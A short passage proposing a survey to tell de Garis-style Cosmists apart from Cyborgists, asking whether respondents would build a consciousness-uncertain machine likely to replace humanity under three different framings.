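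A survey could also separate Cosmists from people who only sound like them. Researchers could describe a machine that will probably replace humanity and ask respondents whether they would build it. The first group would read that the machine is conscious and will carry copies of their minds, the second that it is conscious but will preserve nobody, and the third that no one can tell whether it feels anything or what it wants. De Garis's model predicts that some people in the third group would still say yes. If only people in the first group said yes, they would be Cyborgists hoping to live forever.
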